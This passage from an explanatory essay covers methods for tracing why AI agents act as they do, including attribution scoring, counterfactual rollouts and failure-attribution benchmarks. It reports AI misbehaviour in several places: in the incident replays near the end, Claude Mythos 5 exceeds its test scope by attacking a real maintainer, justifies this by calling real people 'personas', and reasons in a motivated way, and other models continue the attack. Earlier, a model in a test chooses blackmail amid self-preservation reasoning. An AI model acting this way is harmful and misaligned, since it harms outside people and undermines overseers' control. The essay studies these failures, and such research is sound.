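An action may also have several causes, each explaining a different part of it. When an agent cancels a flight, the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while the booking code came from an earlier message. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the investigator's question part of the input. In the rates.py run, the user's request explains why the agent edited a file, but the agent's own claim probably explains why it chose that file.

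Their method, published in September 2026, uses small open models with 2 or 3 billion parameters. The software first writes an alternative to the real action that leaves out whatever the question is about. For a question about the booking code, the alternative would be to proceed without committing to that code. The small model reads the history and a choice between the real action and the alternative, and the software measures how strongly the model prefers the real one. It repeats this with the labels of the two options swapped and takes the average, $J$. Each token $i$ in the history then gets the score

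$$w_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} J \rVert_1 \; e^{R_i/\tau}$$

The first factor is a gradient score, which measures how sensitive the preference is to the numbers $e_i$ that represent the token. In the second factor, $R_i$ is the similarity between the token and the question, and $\tau$ controls how much that similarity counts. The software adds up the scores within each step and divides the sum by the square root of the step's length, so that long steps don't rank highest just because they are long.

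To test it, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about actions by GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled source first on the GPT-4.1 questions, with three small models doing the scoring.

| Method | Passes through the model | Seconds per question | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ContextCite | 64 | 9.9–16.0 | 42% | 38% | 37% |
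| Leave-one-out | 41 | 9.6–12.9 | 45% | 32% | 34% |
| Temporal gain | 41 | 6.1–7.1 | 26% | 0.1% | 7% |
| Question-based method | 3 | 2.1–2.8 | 38% | 57% | 54% |

The new method was the fastest with every model and the most accurate with two of the three, but it had an advantage because the older methods weren't given the question. With Granite, temporal gain almost never ranked the source first, but it ranked the source in the top three 42% of the time. Something else seems to have ranked first, as with the refusals.

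The full system combines all three small models and uses a slightly larger one to settle disagreements. It found the right source for 64.5% of questions, taking 7.4 seconds per question. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to read the transcript and answer directly, found it for 60.4% in 14.1 seconds, and GPT-4.1 for 57.1% in 10.5 seconds. The times aren't strictly comparable, since the small models ran on the researchers' own hardware, and newer commercial models might well do better. The results depended heavily on the kind of question.

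| Question | Small models together | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which policy governed the action? | 86% | 54% |
| Where did this value come from? | 37% | 68% |
| Which earlier failure led to the action? | 42% | 22% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 95% | 99% |

When the small models misidentified the source of a value, they chose a later mention of it 73% of the time. In one case, an agent looked up a customer's postcode, used it to update an order, and later used it again. The system chose the first update as the source instead of the lookup. This is a serious mistake for anyone studying an agent's own outputs, because it treats a value the agent copied as one it originated.

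Liu and colleagues say that their method traces the visible basis of an action, which is different from what caused it inside the acting model. On trajectories from Qwen3.5-9B, they compared substitute models with Qwen3.5-9B itself. Granite's 2-billion-parameter model matched the agent's actions much less often than Qwen3.5-9B did, but it was better at finding the labelled sources. If the labels recorded what caused Qwen3.5-9B's actions, we would expect Qwen3.5-9B to be better at finding them. The labels probably record where the information came from instead, which any good reader can identify. Even so, at least one of the two reviewers questioned the labelled source for 17.6% of the questions, because another source was also plausible.

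### Has anyone added up the shares?

No published study appears to measure how much causal influence instructions, observations and the agent's own outputs each have in total across a set of agent runs. *AgentSHAP* (2025) computes Shapley values for the tools available to an agent, not for the parts of its history.

The closest figures available measure attention. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer hard questions by searching. Observations made up over 85% of the text in the context but received less attention than the agent's own reasoning, and observations from before the most recent turns received much less attention than newer ones. By contrast, *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) found that agents choosing an action gave more total attention to the prompt than to their reasoning, partly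 because the prompts were much longer.

Neither result measures how much the agent's own earlier outputs caused an action. When an agent attends to its own summary of a web page, for example, the attention goes to the agent's words even though the content came from the page.

Zhang and colleagues also hid all but the five most recent sets of tool results from the agent's context, leaving its reasoning and tool calls in place. Accuracy rose in 16 of 17 combinations of model and search engine on their main test, by up to 11.7 percentage points. So these agents could do without most of their old observations as long as they kept their earlier reasoning and tool calls. But they could also reopen any page, and they made 20 to 92 more tool calls per question when the old results were hidden. The experiment measured success on the whole task, so we can't infer from it what drove any particular action.

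Temporal gains could supply the missing shares, because they add up. In the rates.py example, the instruction's share is 65%, the observations' 6% and the agent's own claim's 29%. These shares depend on the edit's probability before the model has read anything. Qian and colleagues don't define that probability, because their gains start with the second component. The example set it at 0.05. If it were 0.15, the instruction's share would fall to 41% and the claim's would rise to 48%, even though the claim and its effect would be the same.

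## Which earlier step changed how the run ended?

Suppose the fault in the rates.py run was actually in convert.py. The agent's claim raised the probability of the wrong edit from 0.40 to 0.80. But if the agent would then notice the total was still wrong and fix its mistake nine times in ten, the claim raised the chance of a failed run by only 0.04. Scores computed with the transcript and action held fixed can't reflect this recovery. To find out whether a step changed how the run ended, a researcher has to change the step and let the agent continue from there.

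### Changing a step and running on

The basic procedure is simple:

1. Choose a step and restore the context, files and databases to their state just before it.
2. Put the original step back and let the agent continue to the end, many times over.
3. Return to the same point, put in a different step, and run the agent the same number of times.
4. Compare how often the two groups fail.

The second part is needed even though the original run has already failed, because that run may have failed through bad luck later on, and a plain rerun might have succeeded without any correction.

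In an invented test of the rates.py run, a researcher replaces the claim with "the mistake could be in rates.py or convert.py". With the original claim, 18 of 20 rollouts fail. With the correction, 6 of 20 fail. If $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the two failure rates and $n$ is the number of rollouts in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$\hat p_1 - \hat p_2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1) + \hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n}} = 0.60 \pm 0.24$$

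That is 36 to 84 percentage points. The formula is unreliable for groups this small. Newcombe's method handles them better and gives 30 to 77. The claim clearly mattered, but 40 rollouts are too few to estimate the size of its effect precisely. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 115 rollouts in each group.

The cost rises quickly when nobody knows which step to test. Running 20 rollouts of each kind at every step of a 40-step run would take 1,600 rollouts. The researcher can halve this by letting the model rewrite each step instead of supplying a correction. Let $F_t$ be the failure rate when the agent restarts just before step $t$. The effect of the step that actually happened, compared with what the model would typically have done there, is

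$$F_{t+1} - F_t$$

One set of rollouts at each of the 40 starting points is then enough, for a total of 800 rollouts. Like temporal gains, these effects telescope. For a failed run, they add up to $1 - F_1$, because the finished run has a failure rate of 1. If the agent fails 35% of the time from the start, the effects of the steps in this run add up to 65 percentage points.

A search that repeatedly halves the run needs even fewer rollouts. The researcher restarts the run from the middle, checks whether failure is already likely from there, and moves to the half in which the failure rate jumps. Six restart points, or 120 rollouts, are usually enough for a 40-step run, but the search can lead to the wrong step if the agent went wrong, recovered and went wrong again. With any of these methods, some harmless steps will look important by chance, so the researcher should retest the leading candidates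 with fresh rollouts.

If a tool always returns the same result for the same call, the agent's call determines the observation, so the whole change in the failure rate counts as an effect of the agent's output. To measure what the observation contributed, the researcher has to change the tool's result without changing the call.

### Letting the model write the replacement

A hand-written correction may be text the model would almost never write, and models sometimes detect or react to such edits. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue for resampling instead. They cut a model's reasoning just before a chosen sentence and have the model continue from there many times. To study a particular idea, they select the continuations that contain it. In decision-making tasks, hand-written edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling.

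In one test, a model acting as an agent could resort to blackmail. Some sentences in its reasoning mentioned self-preservation, but resampling them had little effect on whether it chose blackmail. A reader who assumed that this seemingly obvious motive caused the choice would probably have been wrong.

One problem with resampling is that a removed idea can come back. If the agent doesn't name rates.py at step 2, it may do so at step 3. Suppose nine in ten fresh attempts at step 2 contain the claim, and it appears later in half of the runs that lack it there. Suppose also that the failure rate is 90% when the claim appears at any point and 30% when it never does.

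| What the researcher does | Failure rate | Apparent effect of the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the original step | 90% | |
| Resamples the step and keeps every attempt | 87% | 3 points |
| Resamples the step and keeps only attempts without the claim | 60% | 30 points |
| Also resamples any later step that brings the claim back | 30% | 60 points |

The 3 points measure only chance in this attempt. The 60 points measure the claim's effect on a run when it stays in place. An engineer who deletes the claim once and then leaves the agent alone should expect an effect of about 30 points.

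*Thought Branches* defines resilience as the number of rounds of resampling it takes to keep an idea from reappearing. Statements about plans were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects. We'd expect this pattern if the plan drives the outcome and the earlier context keeps producing the plan.

The last two rows of the table select runs by what the model wrote, so a difference in outcomes may have another cause. The agent may have avoided blaming rates.py because it happened to open convert.py first, and opening that file could be why those runs succeeded. Resampling a single sentence while keeping everything before it fixed limits this problem, but the longer the stretch of text that the researcher filters, the more the groups can differ in other ways.

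### Finding the step by reading

Most work on failed runs has a person or a model read the transcript and name the step that caused the failure, without using rollouts. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Each log is labeled with the agent responsible and the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best method identified the agent in 53.5% of cases but the step in only 14.2%. Chen and colleagues list two newer efforts to locate the agent or step at fault, TraceElephant and AgentRx.

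Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, published in January, apply a similar definition to runs that end in a plausible but wrong answer. Let $y(\tau)$ be the answer that trajectory $\tau$ produced and $y^{\text{gt}}$ the correct one. Replace step $t$ with a correct version, let the agent carry on, and call the new trajectory $\tau^{(t)}$. The responsible steps, and the one the benchmark asks for, are

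$$\mathcal{H}(\tau) = \{\,t : y(\tau) \neq y^{\text{gt}} \text{ and } y(\tau^{(t)}) = y^{\text{gt}}\,\}, \qquad t^* = \min \mathcal{H}(\tau)$$

This definition treats a rerun as having only one possible ending. In the rates.py test, 14 of 20 corrected runs succeeded, so the claim would count as responsible after a single rerun only 70% of the time. A harmless step early in the same run could also count as responsible by luck, since the agent sometimes succeeds without any correction. And if the agent would make a second fatal error regardless of the first, correcting either one alone might not make the run succeed, and no step would count as responsible. To be workable, the definition needs a threshold, such as a 30-point fall in the failure rate.

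In practice, ten annotators with graduate training labelled the runs. They read each run alongside a worked solution drafted by language models and traced the error back to the earliest step that seemed to cause it. Before discussing their disagreements, they chose the same step 78% of the time, which is respectable for such a hard task. But the main account of the labelling mentions no rollouts, so a label records where experts think the run went wrong rather than the result of fixing that step.

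The dataset contains 693 runs, 443 of them with a wrong answer. They average 7.6 steps, which is very short by current standards, and most of the agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues tested 13 models as investigators. The table gives the share of runs in which a model named the labelled step.

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of five commercial models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
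| Planning (invented facts or the wrong subgoals) | 31% | 25% | 27% |
| Retrieval (poor searches, false sources or misreported ones) | 27% | 45% | 35% |
| Reasoning | 58% | 64% | 55% |
| False information from the user | 40% | 51% | 48% |
| Tool use (missing, needless or badly specified calls) | 5% | 15% | 12% |
| All | 33% | 41% | 36% |

Random guessing would score about 9%. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 43%, the highest in the study, when it read the run one step at a time and stopped at the first error, though this used more than three times as many tokens. Average accuracy across three of the models fell from 30% on runs of at most five steps to 11% on runs of eleven or more.

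The benchmark made the task harder than usual for these models. It dropped every run on which four of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all agreed about the answer and the faulty step, and those four were then tested on the remaining runs. The scores therefore cover only disputed cases. Newer models have since replaced these, and I expect them to do better, but the gap between reasoning and tool use may well persist. A reader can check a sum on the page, whereas judging a tool call often requires knowing what a different call would have returned. Rerunning the agent should help most in those cases.

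### Do the labels separate the agent's words from its observations?

None of these labels directly identifies a step where the agent followed its own earlier words despite what it had just observed. Liu and colleagues count a thought, an action and the resulting observation as one step, so if a run went wrong at step 4, the step number doesn't show whether the thought was unfounded or the tool returned something false.

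Their subtypes help a little. "Context misalign" means that the agent retrieved false material, so the fault is in an observation. "Summarize misalign" means that the agent misrepresented material it had retrieved, so the fault is in its own output. Errors in reasoning about the context are also the agent's own. But an agent can misread a log because the log is confusing or because an earlier claim misled it, and both cases would get the same label.

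Annotators could separate them by adding two labels, one for whether evidence against the error was already in the context and one for whether the agent had earlier made a claim containing the same error. In the rates.py run with the clear second log line, both answers would be yes. Even then, only rerunning the agent without that claim would show whether the claim caused the later error.

### A real attack, replayed

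A security incident in July 2026 gave researchers a reason to run experiments of this kind on a current model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Mythos 5 instead tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person with no connection to the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

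During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though AISI had invented them for the exercise. This suggests that the agent's own false claim drove the attack, just as "rates.py is the cause" may have driven the edit. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation by replaying the run with different information. They stopped the transcript just before the model submitted the code, had the software compact it into a summary, edited the summary, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access supplied the tool results, so the replays put nobody at risk.

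Compaction can pass on an agent's false claim after removing the observations that might have corrected it. Here, the unedited summary kept "persona" and similar words, which the researchers replaced with neutral terms in every replay. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, the task never mentioned the maintainer, the maintainer was out of scope, and the attack would affect real people.

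Even with all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs (95% interval for the true rate, 87% to 100%). When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs (4% to 30%).

The false label was therefore not necessary for the attack, at least by that late stage of the run. The explicit prohibition made most of the difference, although the facts already in the summary should have made it unnecessary. The prohibition was also oddly placed, among what the model would take to be notes on its own work. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such limits would often come from the system prompt or the user, and a model might obey them more reliably when they come from those sources.

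The model's answers about the attack were a poor guide to what it would do. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked just as often. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also attacked frequently in situations where they said this would harm real people. For some of them, the gap between what they said and what they did almost closed when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

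### The claim came back

With the word "persona" removed, Mythos 5 still said the maintainer was simulated. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked it about the maintainer after every turn, and it gave this answer more often as the attack went on. Something in the model or the rest of the context kept regenerating the claim, much as a model can return to a deleted plan when its reasoning is resampled.

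New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. Claude Opus 5 read the tool calls and results from these runs, without the agent's reasoning, and judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, made no difference in 6 and supported a link in 1. The false belief more likely came from the agent's own continuing attack. But the clarifications were also further in the past with each turn, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

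Some of the model's arguments used its own actions as evidence. In 21% of answers, it noted that the maintainer's project matched the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. In 2%, it cited material that it had posted itself. Both are real counterparts of the lopsided log in the rates.py example and the self-delusion in the prize-or-frog problem.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning because the invalid arguments they identified always favoured carrying on. They suggest that training may have rewarded reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but they call their evidence indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic looked for a cause in training after separate incidents of its own. It could not find a single root cause, but it found that biased reasoning had decreased in its models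 over time.

Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, never attacked in the replays. This may be because it was better trained or because it was more aware that someone could be testing it. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), and it's impossible to tell from the replays.

### What nobody removed

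The clarifications changed facts that the agent could have learned from observations, and the last addition worked like an instruction. But every version of the summary kept the agent's record of the attack so far and its ranked list of next steps, which still began with the attack. The replays therefore don't measure how much of the behaviour came from that plan rather than from the original instruction to capture the data or from habits learned in training. A version that kept the clarifications but deleted the list would help separate these causes, as would one that kept the list but started it with legitimate work on the simulated network.

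Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its companion to AISI's investigation, reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of some kind in 9 of AISI's 43 original runs, or 21%. When replayed from the point where it was about to submit the code, it continued every time. The comparison is rough because the replays used simulated tools and edited summaries, but it suggests that whatever committed this run to the attack happened well before the point where the replays began. Twenty rollouts from each of a few earlier points could also show where the rate jumped, and whether it jumped after an observation or after something the model wrote.

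Results from other models also suggest that a model is more likely to attack when an attack is already under way. In a separate evaluation, Järviniemi and colleagues started models on 100 invented challenges, each with a summary of failed attempts but no attack in progress. GPT-5.5 delivered malicious code to an outsider in none of its 500 runs, and Claude Opus 5 did so in about 1% of its 500. Yet both frequently continued the attack when they took over Mythos 5's run.

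Part of that contrast comes from the scoring, since the replays counted even preparing a further attack as continuing. GPT-5.5 also stopped mainly because of practical obstacles in the new challenges, not because it judged the attack wrong. As with the earlier tests of continued misconduct, a fair comparison would run the same challenge with and without the record of the attack.
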